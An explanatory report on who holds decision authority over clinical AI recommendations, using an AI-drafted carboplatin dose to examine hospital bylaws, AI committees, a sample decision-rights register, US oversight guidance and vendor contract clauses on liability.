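# Who decides when clinical AI recommends care: assigning decision authority and enforcing human oversight

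## From an AI recommendation to a decision about care

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to suggest diagnoses, estimate risks, draft prescriptions and propose referrals. These outputs affect a patient only when a person or other software acts on them. Decision authority is the right to accept, change, refuse or stop the care that an AI system recommends. A hospital policy, contract or law can give that right to a particular person or role, such as the treating oncologist, who is then the named decision-maker. "Named decision authority" describes this arrangement but is not a legal term, so a contract that uses the phrase must still specify what the named person may do.

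Three parties are involved. The developer builds and supplies the AI system. The deployer, such as a hospital, clinic or insurer, puts it into use. The clinician, such as a doctor, pharmacist or nurse, sees the output while caring for a patient. Much of this happens in the electronic health record, the software that holds a patient's history, test results and treatment instructions. A clinical order is an instruction in that record to give a drug, run a test or make a referral, and it authorises other staff to act.

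For decades the electronic health record worked mainly as an archive. In February 2026 two major suppliers added AI to the part of the record where orders are created, according to *CIOs weigh opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent to create orders for tests, prescriptions and referrals during a visit, and Epic released a tool that listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders. Oracle says physicians can easily review and approve its agent's drafts. J.D. Whitlock, chief information officer of Dayton Children's in Ohio, told Becker's that suppliers are releasing such features faster than many health systems can absorb them. This pace is awkward for health systems because, as deployers, they have to decide who approves what.

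### One chemotherapy dose, from draft to drip

Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, describe an oncology service where an AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient whose kidney function is declining. The draft looks plausible, but it may miss the local protocol, a recent dose adjustment or the trend in the laboratory results. They leave the drug open. Carboplatin, a standard drug for lung and gynaecological cancers, is a convenient choice, because the kidneys clear it and its dose comes from a one-line formula. The kidney-injury guideline *Clinical questions and good practice statements of clinical practice guidelines* gives the formula, which oncologists know as the Calvert formula:

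dose in mg = target AUC × (GFR + 25)

GFR, the glomerular filtration rate, measures how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres. AUC, the area under the curve, measures the patient's total exposure to the drug over time, and oncologists often aim for a value between 5 and 7. With a target of 5, a patient with a GFR of 90 needs 5 × 115 = 575 mg, while a patient with a GFR of 50 needs only 375 mg. Suppose the AI system takes the 90 from an old blood test and the true figure is now 50. It drafts 575 mg, 53% too much, and the patient's exposure would be about 7.7 instead of 5. The extra drug would add little benefit, since its effect on tumours nearly levels off at an AUC of 5 to 7. It could also do harm, because exposure correlates strongly with how far the patient's platelets fall, as *Integrating International Consensus Guidelines for Anticancer Drug Dosing in Kidney Dysfunction*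 explains.

Clinicians can make dosing errors without AI. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes an elderly patient with bladder cancer who received a dose 46.1% above the ideal one because the prescriber used a formula to estimate kidney function instead of a direct measurement. *User Beware*, a case series on patients with kidney impairment by Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), found that language models also gave inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations.

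**Recommendation.** At this point the 575 mg is only a suggestion. The developer shapes it through the model's design, and the deployer by choosing which laboratory results reach the model and how quickly. HL7's *RequestIntent* (2023), a draft code list from the body that maintains a widely used format for exchanging health records, separates a "proposal", which does not authorise action, from an "order", which does. The list also includes a "reflex order", an authorisation that software generates automatically based on an earlier order and its first results. An instruction can therefore have the full status of an order even if no person has looked at it.

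**Review.** Several people could now notice that the 90 is out of date. Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026), in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, asked 18 people in English cancer care about a proposed machine-learning tool that predicts kidney and liver deterioration during chemotherapy. Specialist doctors did most of the prescribing. Pharmacists helped to set doses and checked prescriptions against the blood results, which nurses also reviewed. Protocols required a blood chemistry check before treatment, but results often came late, and one doctor described chasing most of them after clinic. When results are late, a reviewer may have nothing newer than the figure the AI system used. The tool is partly intended to reduce blood tests for low-risk patients, which would spare them needles and visits but also remove some of the evidence that could show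 the tool was wrong.

Authorisation turns the proposal into an order. The joint standards of the American Society of Clinical Oncology and the Oncology Nursing Society, *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024), require the signature of a licensed practitioner whom the health care organisation has found qualified. The record must also contain the variables used to calculate the dose, the changes in them that call for recalculation, and the findings that would require staff to hold or modify the dose. For carboplatin, *Prevention and Management of Carboplatin Nephrotoxicity* recommends recalculating when GFR changes by 20% or more. Here GFR fell from 90 to 50, a 44% drop, so the oncologist can change the dose to 375 mg, ask for a direct measurement of kidney function, or postpone the cycle. She can also sign for 575 mg. United States hospital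 rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require the ordering practitioner, or another practitioner responsible for the patient, to authenticate each order promptly.

**Execution.** At Grenoble Alpes University Hospital in France, electronically signing a chemotherapy prescription sends it to the pharmacy software, and a pharmacist analyses it before anyone gives the drug, according to *Clinical, economic and organizational impact of pharmacist interventions on injectable antineoplastic prescriptions*. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* reports that pharmacists in United States hospitals review orders against the patient's kidney function before dispensing, with exceptions for urgent care.

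ASCO then asks for four separate verifications of an infused drug. The first, before preparation, covers the dose calculation and its variables. The second covers the vial, the concentration and the volume. At least two licensed clinicians carry out the last two, confirming the drug, dose and rate in the third and the patient's identity and the pump settings in the fourth. Only the first checks how the dose was calculated, so a correctly prepared bag of 575 mg would pass the other three because it matches the order.

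A pharmacist who spots a problem with an order may not be able to correct it alone. *Quality improvement for parenteral nutrition in hospital*, a study of intravenous feeding, describes a service in which the pharmacist proposes a change and the prescriber has to approve it before the order is mixed. The ASCO standards make chemotherapy easier to stop than to start, because they allow verbal orders only to hold or stop it.

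**Follow-up.** After the infusion, clinicians assess side effects at each visit, repeat blood and organ-function tests at set intervals and record any change of dose. The same standards call for a policy on reporting medication errors and near misses. Someone has to connect a low platelet count with the 575 mg dose, and that dose with the old blood test. If that is no one's job, clinicians could easily mistake the low count for an ordinary side effect of chemotherapy, and the AI system could draft the next cycle from the same bad figure.

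### Doing the task, deciding, and answering for it

The oncologist, the pharmacist, the nurse and the software play different roles in this case. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task execution, decision authority and accountability. Task execution is doing the work, whether a person or software does it. Decision authority is the power to choose a course of care, approve it, put it into effect or stop it. Accountability is the responsibility to explain the decision afterwards, investigate any failure, tell the people affected and arrange a remedy.

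In the example, calculating the dose is the software's task and starting the drip is the nurse's, while the oncologist has authority over the dose. Accountability can lie with others. Pan and colleagues would divide it by what each party controls: the physician answers for judgement in the individual case, the institution for local testing, integration and monitoring, and the developer for the model's design and known limitations. That seems fair, but all three can contribute to a single wrong dose. The hospital's laboratory feed was slow, the model did not flag the age of its data, and the oncologist signed without looking. The proposal does not settle how much of the harm each should then answer for, which raises the question of liability.

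El Arab and colleagues reviewed evidence on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps and adjust as they go. They searched five databases for studies published up to 10 September 2026 and included 28 reports related to nursing. Four of these covered workflows with real patients, and in all four a nurse or physician kept final authority over clinical decisions.

Clinicians with the final say had very different amounts of control in practice. In one study, an automated voice system made 1,606 calls to patients before procedures, and a registered nurse had to review and attest every one. In another, a randomised trial with 2,164 patients in its analysis, patients at an outpatient reception talked mainly to a chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software detected uncertainty in an answer. The software missed six of the 40 answers that the researchers later identified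 as uncertain or potentially harmful, so the nurse formally had authority over those six but received no prompt to use it.

None of the 28 reports in El Arab and colleagues' review evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error, or compared ways of assigning responsibility. The reviewers regard this as a gap in evaluation and reporting, and the hospitals concerned may well have had arrangements that no one wrote up. The review found no study in this field that tested which arrangement best protects a patient after an error. It covers only nursing and closely related work, in English-language journals, so its findings can't be generalized to all of medicine. The reviewers are also concerned that nurses may remain answerable for outputs they have too little information or power to control, though no study in the set had tested this.

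### In, on and out of the loop

Hospitals, regulators and vendors more often describe human involvement with three labels. *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, a graphic from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), defines them by how much human oversight remains. With a human in the loop, a person approves before anything happens. With a human on the loop, the AI acts independently while a person supervises and intervenes if needed. With the human out of the loop, the AI decides and acts without human review.

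Papers define a human "on the loop" differently. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes this oversight as "asynchronous", meaning that the software starts the action and staff review it afterwards. *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation* describes a person who monitors the system and can intervene when it crosses a preset threshold. The difference hardly matters for a reminder letter, but for a carboplatin infusion it determines whether staff can stop the pump or only discover the next morning that the patient has received the whole bag. Even the systems that Poursoltan and colleagues class as "automated" pass difficult cases to staff.

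Even with agreed definitions, the labels would not establish who decides, because they specify when a human is involved but not which human or with what powers. Poursoltan and colleagues define the "human" as health system staff, as opposed to patients, without specifying which staff. The oncologist, the pharmacist and the nurses who check the bag are all in the loop for the chemotherapy dose. If the pharmacist wants 375 mg and the oncologist wants 575 mg, the label doesn't determine whose decision stands. A hospital could accurately describe its workflow as human-in-the-loop without having settled whether a junior doctor may accept the draft.

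European law comes somewhat closer to specifying who decides. According to the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*, healthcare facilities must designate qualified staff to supervise each high-risk AI system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. But the person who supervises a system may not be the person who decides a particular patient's dose.

### Who is named, and what makes the naming effective

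That leaves two questions about any arrangement. The first is who has the authority to decide, for which recommendations and with which powers. The second is what makes that authority effective, so that the person who holds it can refuse a recommendation and sometimes does.

Pan and colleagues put final chemotherapy dosing among the tasks that no one may delegate to AI. The system may supply information or options, but a physician must decide and attest to the decision. Their framework does allow AI to flag a possible kidney problem under supervision. They built the framework from existing literature and have not tested it in a hospital. It rests more on a view about responsibility than on a belief that people calculate better. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the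 disagreements.

A signature documents a checkpoint, as El Arab and colleagues put it, but it proves little about whether the signer had control. Control depends on information, time, competence, independence and a practical way to interrupt the process. A hospital can try to secure these conditions through a rule that staff must follow, or through an approval gate, a point in the software where the order waits for an authorised person. With either one, the reviewer may still rely on the AI's answer without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

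Nurses have long faced a similar difficulty. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first one gives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which staff carried out more than 90% of the double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of them, the first nurse's information or behaviour had already influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review advises the second nurse to work from the original order and look at the first nurse's result only afterwards. An oncologist who works out 375 mg from today's blood test before opening the AI draft follows much the same advice. One who finds 575 mg already filled in above an "approve" button is in the same position as a second nurse who has already heard the first nurse's answer.

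## How hospitals write down who decides

An oncologist who refuses the 575 mg draft is using a right that her hospital gave her in writing, usually in documents older than any clinical AI. No single document covers all of it. The medical staff's bylaws and her clinical privileges determine what she may prescribe, while newer documents, such as an AI committee's charter, determine which software drafts the prescription. A hospital that adds AI to its ordering system inherits these documents along with their gaps, which did little harm while only people proposed doses.

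### Bylaws, privileges and standing orders

Bylaws are the rules a hospital's doctors use to organise themselves, and the hospital's governing body must approve them. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations requires hospitals to have bylaws that state the duties and privileges of each category of staff and the criteria for granting privileges to individuals. A clinical privilege allows one practitioner to do a specified kind of work, such as prescribing chemotherapy. The governing body grants it after the medical staff reviews the applicant's training and record.

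A privilege therefore belongs to a named person but isn't tied to a particular patient. If six oncologists hold the chemotherapy privilege, any of them could sign for 375 mg, and the bylaws don't determine which of them should. The responsible physician field in the patient's record usually settles that, but its accuracy depends on whoever last updated it.

Privileges are also well suited to setting conditions on the use of AI. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), mentions credentialing as one way to set competency expectations for users of high-risk tools. For example, a hospital could bar an oncologist from approving AI-drafted doses until she had learned where the tool gets its kidney function figures, though she could still prescribe without the tool.

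Under a delegation protocol, the medical staff authorises pharmacists or nurses to make part of a decision within written limits, as far as local law allows. Pharmacists in many hospitals adjust doses of the blood thinner warfarin this way, using a blood test that measures clotting. A similar protocol could let an oncology pharmacist recalculate the carboplatin dose whenever GFR has changed by 20% or more, and correct 575 mg to 375 mg herself. Without one, she has to go back to the prescriber, like the pharmacist in the intravenous feeding service. The protocol should also state whether she may accept an AI draft in place of her own calculation, because a doctor who agreed to let a pharmacist do the calculation may not have agreed to let software do it.

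Standing orders let care begin before any prescriber has seen the patient. For example, a nurse might give a flu vaccine to every patient over 65 who has no listed reason to avoid it. Federal rules allow this if the standing order follows recognised, evidence-based guidelines and the medical staff and the nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved it and review it regularly. A responsible practitioner must still authenticate the order, as with any other.

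In effect, the people who approved the standing order decided in advance for everyone who fits the criteria. That is reasonable when any nurse can check the criteria, such as age over 65. If the criterion becomes "AI risk score above 0.7", the approvers have accepted a judgement that nobody can easily inspect in the individual case and that may change when the vendor updates the model. A hospital could therefore give an AI system effective authority over an order without having written down that it meant to.

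### The AI committee and the approval record

Decisions about the tool itself, rather than the patient, increasingly go to an AI committee. Its charter can let it approve or refuse a tool, restrict the tool to certain patients and set conditions. *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable* (Justice, 2025) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, recommends three tiers: executives set priorities and delegate responsibility, advisory councils review the technology, and front-line staff in each specialty help to develop and deploy it. The AMA also advises health systems to write rules for permitted and prohibited uses, according to *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems* (Becker's Hospital Review).

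Committee membership tends to be broad. The committee at UMass Memorial Health includes clinicians, IT staff, lawyers, risk managers, ethicists and staff who work on health equity, Cheney reports in the trade publication HealthLeaders. Joyce and colleagues describe how Bryan Health System divides the assessment of proposed tools among five groups: clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Each group has its own 12-question assessment, and a central workgroup decides which tools need all five. The workgroup then gives the implementation team a combined risk profile, which can cover who will own the tool in daily operation.

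None of these committees signs for an individual patient's dose, and some decisions do not clearly belong to either the committee or the clinician at the bedside. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, use the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice about purpose, threshold, population or priority that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying to the public. The proposed English tool for predicting kidney and liver deterioration would involve such a choice, because someone has to decide how low a patient's predicted risk must be before the service skips her blood test. An engineer could set that threshold while configuring the software, and the committee could approve the tool without discussing it, although it determines how many patients are treated without a new result.

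Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool in the organisation, listing its purpose, intended users, conditions of use and the person accountable for it. Some health systems also record the model version, known risks and approval status. Recording the version helps a hospital notice when a tool has changed since it was approved. For example, approval of a tool that reads blood tests from the past week does not necessarily cover an update that reads them from the past month. Joyce and colleagues advise that changes to a tool may call for a new review.

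### Deciding for the patient, owning the tool, switching it off

The inventory's "accountable person" is responsible for the AI tool, but that role carries no authority over an individual patient's treatment, such as whether to give carboplatin. Joyce and colleagues describe two owners for each tool, a business owner or champion who knows the clinical workflow and a technology owner who knows the software. A hospital that buys its tool from a vendor still needs its own technology owner, and some appoint a member of the IT staff. At Duke Health, every AI tool has a clinical owner and a model owner, who are accountable for its deployment.

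The oncologist sees the error in only one patient. If she changes 575 mg to 375 mg without reporting it, the software can make the same mistake with the next patient whose results are late. If someone collects the corrections, the clinical owner can see that oncologists have corrected the tool eleven times this month, but she usually finds out too late to help any of those patients.

The tool's owner should not be the only one with the power to suspend it. The owner may well have argued for buying the tool, and switching it off means admitting to colleagues that something has gone wrong. Joyce and colleagues want a separate governance team to oversee each deployment, with as little overlap in membership as possible. Liu and Liu go further and propose letting a named actor outside the deploying team trigger a review. For high-impact uses, or uses that patients can't realistically avoid, they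 would formally give representatives of the people affected the power to require reconsideration or pause the tool. They say these proposals still need evaluation.

Small hospitals will find the separation difficult because their only oncology pharmacist may be the tool's champion, its most frequent user and the first person to notice a fault. Liu and Liu suggest that smaller organisations use existing advisory bodies and shared regional resources. These could at least supply an outsider for the review, though an outsider is less useful when someone needs to stop the software within the hour.

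Suspending a tool also requires a fallback. If the dosing tool goes down while patients are waiting for treatment, the pharmacists have to calculate doses by hand, and someone must have kept the worksheet up to date. Joyce and colleagues include a substitute workflow among the things a deployment team should prepare before a tool goes live.

### A register entry for the carboplatin draft

A decision-rights register lists these assignments, with one entry for each kind of AI recommendation. A hospital could keep the register as a separate document or add its fields to the tool inventory. The entry below is invented for the chemotherapy example, and a real hospital would have to choose its own time limits.

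| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted AI action | Draft a carboplatin dose for an adult patient, showing the GFR used and the date of the blood test. The tool may not sign an order, send one to the pharmacy or change one that an oncologist has signed. |
| Named decision-maker | The oncologist whom the record lists as responsible for this course of chemotherapy. She must hold the chemotherapy privilege. |
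| Deputy | The on-call oncologist, who must hold the same privilege. Resident doctors, pharmacists and nurses may not approve the dose. |
| Time limit | The draft expires after 24 hours, or at once if a new result changes GFR by 20% or more. |
| No answer | After two hours the request goes to the deputy. If the deputy does not answer within an hour, the dose waits. |
| Disagreement | Any clinician treating the patient may hold the dose. The clinical lead for chemotherapy decides by the end of the next working day and records the reasons. |
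| Owners of the tool | Clinical owner: the lead oncology pharmacist. Technology owner: the IT analyst for oncology systems. |
| Who may switch it off | The pharmacist in charge of any shift, for the whole hospital, without asking the owners. Only the chair of the AI committee may switch it back on. |
| While it is off | Pharmacists calculate doses on the standard worksheet, and oncologists sign as usual. |

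The entry's time limit covers drafts but not signed orders. For example, an oncologist approves 575 mg of carboplatin for an inpatient one afternoon. By nine that evening, when a nurse is about to start the drug, a new blood test puts the patient's GFR at 50. A change that large would cancel a draft, but this order is already signed, so it stands, and the patient's safety depends on the nurse or a pharmacist happening to check the new result. The hospital should extend the limit to signed orders that nobody has started.

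Suppose the nurse does look, and holds the dose. The resident on the ward can't change the dose. The on-call oncologist can confirm the hold by telephone, but the ASCO standards do not allow a verbal order for a new dose, so she has to log in and sign for 375 mg. If the hospital never gave her remote access, she can't act as deputy, and the patient waits until morning. For carboplatin, that is usually tolerable. Waiting would be a dangerous default for antibiotics in sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so the register entry would need to send the request quickly to a doctor in the building.

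Suppose the oncologist thinks the fall in GFR reflects a bad blood sample and wants to give 575 mg, while a kidney specialist believes the result and wants 375 mg. The kidney specialist may hold the dose but can't choose another, and the decision goes to the clinical lead for chemotherapy. In a small department the lead could be the same oncologist, so the entry needs to name a substitute. It should probably also require a direct measurement of kidney function before anyone rules, because a test can settle this factual disagreement better than seniority can. The AI draft agrees with the oncologist, but it shouldn't count as a second opinion because its 575 mg comes from the old blood test that the two doctors are arguing about.

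Giving everyone the power to hold a dose also means a cautious colleague could delay a patient's cancer treatment without having to defend an alternative, so the entry gives the lead a deadline.

The most common of these problems is an absent decision-maker. The oncologist goes on leave without updating the record, and the draft sits in her inbox for two hours before it reaches the on-call oncologist. He has the authority to decide, but he has never met the patient and may not know why the patient's last dose was reduced. That is acceptable for one cycle. If the leave lasts three weeks, a colleague should fully take over the patient's care, and someone has to change the responsible-physician field, but the entry does not assign that task to anyone.

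### How precisely the guidance asks for a name

Several recent documents can help American hospitals write such an entry, but most are less specific than the entry needs to be. On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a governance framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. Vaidya (2026) explains in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework addresses the concern that, without human oversight, a mistake could harm a patient before a clinician can intervene.

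Kallur's legal summary sets out the framework's four topics, each with a question. Function covers the task, the intended use, the patients and the clinical setting. Evidence and risk covers what evidence shows that the AI can perform that function and what would happen if it failed. The hospital reviews the AI more rigorously where failure would do more harm. Authority and oversight covers what the AI may do, under what conditions, and what human or institutional supervision it needs. Accountability covers who is responsible for the risks and outcomes. The AMA would assign this responsibility according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm.

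For the dosing tool, the first three topics supply much of the row on permitted AI action. They also make that row provisional, because the AMA holds that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance" and wants hospitals to revisit the evidence and the permitted scope frequently. A hospital might widen the tool's scope after it had drafted thousands of doses correctly, and should narrow it if the tool began to misread laboratory dates. The framework helps much less with the row for the named decision-maker. A hospital could answer "who is responsible?" with a sound division of duties between physicians, the institution and the developer, and still not know who signs tonight's doses. None of the four questions prompts it to appoint a deputy or decide how to break a tie.

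The AMA's framework places no requirements on physicians or developers, and the AMA will use its questions to guide its own work on liability, licensure and regulation, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF. The AMA followed it with a more detailed framework on responsibility on 29 October (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The Federation of State Medical Boards is also preparing recommendations on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct physician supervision. Those will not be binding either, although state boards and legislators could build on them.

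The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published *Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The first of its seven elements calls for written AI policies and formal roles for the people who implement, update and enforce them, according to a summary by the law firm Duane Morris, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). The guidance is fairly definite about these roles, but they concern hospital policy, and the person who enforces an AI policy across a hospital is unlikely to be the person who approves a dose. The Joint Commission and CHAI describe the guidance as an initial, high-level document.

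In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for responsible use of AI, and CHAI published playbooks on subjects such as AI policy, oversight committees and vendors. The certification assesses whether an organisation has sound governance practices but, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out, does not evaluate individual products or uses. It is therefore weak evidence that anyone has filled in the carboplatin entry.

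AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* come closer to the right questions by dividing human involvement into four "loops". In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to shape the tool. In the clinical loop, somebody starts the request, somebody receives and interprets the output, and clinicians accept, change or override it. The governance loop covers who approves a tool, for which setting and on what evidence. The learning loop covers who monitors performance, who manages updates and who bears responsibility when the model changes. A hospital that answered all of these questions would have most of the names for the register, including easily forgotten ones such as the person responsible after an update.

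But AMIA defines human oversight as the work of "a qualified individual or defined group", so a hospital could name a committee every time. The positions are mainly recommendations for policymakers, and they don't specify a deputy, a deadline or a procedure for disagreement. AMIA does make a good argument against the most common shortcut, oversight that amounts to "a clinician reviews the output". It argues that clinicians have years of medical training but little computational training, and that they have limited information about the model at the bedside. It wants people with the relevant expertise to have real influence in all four loops.

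Joyce and colleagues give the most specific guidance on naming people. They tell deployment teams to name the individuals who will carry out safety measures, review monitoring results, manage version updates and make final safety-related decisions. Because they address the safety of the tool, they also leave the question of who chooses the patient's dose to the hospital's older documents. European law requires some assignment of oversight, whereas all of this American guidance is voluntary for hospitals.

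### How many hospitals assign these roles

It is much easier to count how many physicians use AI than how many hospitals have assigned authority over it. Justice reports an AMA finding that 68% of physicians used AI tools in 2024, up from 38%. Joyce and colleagues give no percentage for the assignment of roles, but they judge that clear accountability for each tool is "often lacking in practice". They drew on an expert workshop in September 2025 and on calls with health system representatives. People who attend such a workshop probably come from organisations that take AI governance seriously, so the problem could be more common across hospitals in general. The paper also reports that hospitals differ widely in their capacity to deploy and monitor tools.

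A survey could easily overstate how well hospitals govern AI, because a hospital with an AI committee could truthfully report that it has AI governance even if half its tools had no owner and nobody on the night shift knew how to turn one off. A more useful survey would pick one of the hospital's tools at random and ask who could suspend it at that moment.

### A person, a role or a committee

The register entry above lists roles, not personal names. A nurse who reads "Dr Okafor" knows whom to call, and Dr Okafor knows that the task is hers and can't assume a colleague has dealt with it. But names go out of date. Joyce and colleagues remind hospitals to reassign accountability whenever staff change jobs or leave, and a register with two hundred tools and several names for each would need constant correction. An outdated name may be worse than a blank, because the nurse wastes time calling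 someone who has left.

Naming a role still works after someone resigns, but it has two weaknesses. First, the post may be empty. If the hospital takes four months to replace its lead oncology pharmacist, the dosing tool has no clinical owner during that time, and the register doesn't show the vacancy. Second, the role may fit too many people. "The treating physician" is clear in a clinic with one doctor, but not when an inpatient is under the care of an oncologist, a kidney specialist and a general ward team. The entry avoids the second problem by tying the role to one field in the record and one on-call rota, so that it should lead to exactly one person at any given hour.

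Committees suit decisions that can wait and that affect many patients, such as whether to buy the tool or how old a blood test the tool may use. Liu and Liu want a named institutional body to resolve disputes over deployment, disclose conflicts of interest and publish its reasons along with any dissent. A committee can also look back at results. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in April called for regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. But a committee can't approve a dose at nine in the evening. Each member may also assume that another has read the file, and after an error the patient's family may struggle to find anyone who personally made the decision.

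El Arab and colleagues found no study in nursing that compared ways of assigning responsibility, so the case for any of these arrangements rests on reasoning and ordinary experience of hospitals. On that basis, the register should list roles, and a rota should name the person filling each role on every shift. The audit log, which records what the system proposed and who acted on it, should include that person's name, because "Approved by on-call oncologist" is of little use to an investigator six months later, when eleven people may have held that role.

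## What contracts between hospitals and AI vendors assign

A register binds only the hospital's own staff. It can give the pharmacist in charge the right to switch off the dosing tool and require a log of who approved each draft, but the vendor often runs the software and stores the log. The hospital must then use the supply contract to secure the vendor's cooperation with shutdowns and logging. That contract also affects who pays after a bad dose.

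Hospitals and AI vendors often have two sets of terms between them. Hospital executives sign a master agreement with the vendor, and individual clinicians may separately accept standard terms on a screen before they use the tool. Vendors and hospitals mostly keep master agreements confidential, so outsiders usually see only the standard terms. A large hospital with good lawyers may have obtained better terms in its master agreement.

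### Intended use and clinical judgement

The intended-use clause states what the vendor is selling the tool to do. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026), advises the parties to specify whether a tool assists diagnosis, automates administrative work or sorts patients by risk. The wording matters because a vendor may agree to cover only harm that arises from the intended use.

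A vendor can define that use so narrowly that ordinary practice falls outside it. OpenEvidence supplies a tool that answers doctors' medical questions. Under its *Network Terms of Use* (2025), the information is for "educational and informational purposes only", and the user is solely responsible for evaluating it. Yet the company's website described the product as a copilot for "high-stakes decisions at the point of care", according to extracts in HIFA's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). NBC News, quoted in Currier (2026), reported that about 650,000 American doctors use it and that 60% of searches concern clinical decisions.

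Ontario has warned health care organisations about a similar mismatch in note-writing tools. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on these tools, reports that Ontario advises caution when a vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since health care is usually high-risk. In the chemotherapy example, the contract should list drafting carboplatin doses as an intended use. If it lists only "reference information", every dose the oncology service drafts with the tool falls outside the contract.

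Another clause leaves the decision to the clinician. eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records, uses a section headed "Professional Medical Judgement" to make the customer responsible for confirming the accuracy of what its AI products suggest. Abridge, whose software records visits and drafts notes, similarly states in its *Clinician Terms of Use Agreement* (last updated in December 2022) that clinicians make diagnoses using their own judgement and that Abridge does not practise medicine.

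Such a clause gives the clinician authority, since the vendor cannot later insist that she should have followed the software. It also moves risk to her and her employer, because whoever decides is the obvious person to blame.

The Supreme Court of Alabama considered a clause like this in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart screening after his father died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff ran the tests, and HeartWise entered the figures into its software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition.

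Under HeartWise's licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court used the contract's division of work to decide that HeartWise had undertaken to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return a report, while the doctors were responsible for interpretation and diagnosis. HeartWise therefore won on negligence. The negligence claims against the doctors and their clinic went back to the trial court because those defendants had never asked for judgment on them.

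In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) say HeartWise won because of the licence and because the company was not a "healthcare provider" under state law. The court's opinion is somewhat less favourable to vendors than that suggests. Sampson's widow neither alleged nor had evidence that HeartWise entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme meant for people in their fifties. The court treated data entry and accurate protocols as HeartWise's responsibility, so the vendor of a dosing tool that picks up an old blood test could be in a weaker position than HeartWise was. HeartWise's software applied set protocols and was not a modern AI model, but Mello and Guha found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from other software.

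A decent argument for leaving the decision to the clinician is that the oncologist can examine the patient and find out why the last dose was reduced, while the vendor can't. But the clause makes her responsible even when the software shows her "575 mg" without the date of the blood test, which she needs to judge the dose. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets, but a doctor interpreting an X-ray has the image in front of her.

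Clinicians can lack the time, as well as the information, to check what an AI produces. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* examined online discussions among clinicians about AI-drafted notes. One wrote that "as soon as you hit sign, that hallucination becomes your responsibility", and another that proofreading suffers wherever pay rewards productivity. Forum posts can't show how common the problem is, but the standard clause is the same however little time a doctor has to check a draft.

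### "Hold harmless" clauses before AI

Hospitals and record-system vendors argued over who is responsible for software errors long before language models. Writing in the medical journal JAMA in 2009, the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda criticised "hold harmless" clauses, under which a customer agrees not to make the vendor pay for harm, even when the software is faulty. Vendors reasoned that they could not practise medicine, so clinicians should be accountable for catching errors. Koppel replied that faulty software can create deadly risks that clinicians cannot foresee, Respiratory Therapy reported.

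He also objected to clauses that stopped hospitals from disclosing software problems, even to other customers with the same product. A hospital could then be responsible for catching an error that another hospital had already found but was not allowed to disclose. According to Penn Medicine, Koppel and Kreda wanted professional organisations to oppose blanket hold-harmless clauses and Congress to recognise vendors' responsibilities for safety.

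An executive at ClinLab, a laboratory software vendor, defended such clauses in CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) as justified and common across the information technology industry. A writer on The Health Care Blog pointed out that customers can negotiate a vendor's first draft. That is a fair point for a hospital with a procurement department, but much less so for a doctor who is asked to click "accept." Nobody knew how common the clauses were, because the contracts and many settlements were confidential.

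Some restrictions on sharing information have carried over to AI products. Abridge's 2022 terms forbid clinicians from publishing test results or comparisons with rival products without the company's written consent.

### Who pays: warranties, indemnities, caps and insurance

A warranty is a binding promise about what the software will do, and a disclaimer withdraws or limits it. Abridge warrants that its platform will substantially match its documentation but disclaims any warranty that the platform is accurate or free of errors. AgileMD's *Terms of Service* exclude liability for the software's output and its use. If a dosing tool's documentation never mentions the age of blood tests, a warranty like Abridge's gives the hospital nothing to enforce when the tool uses an old result.

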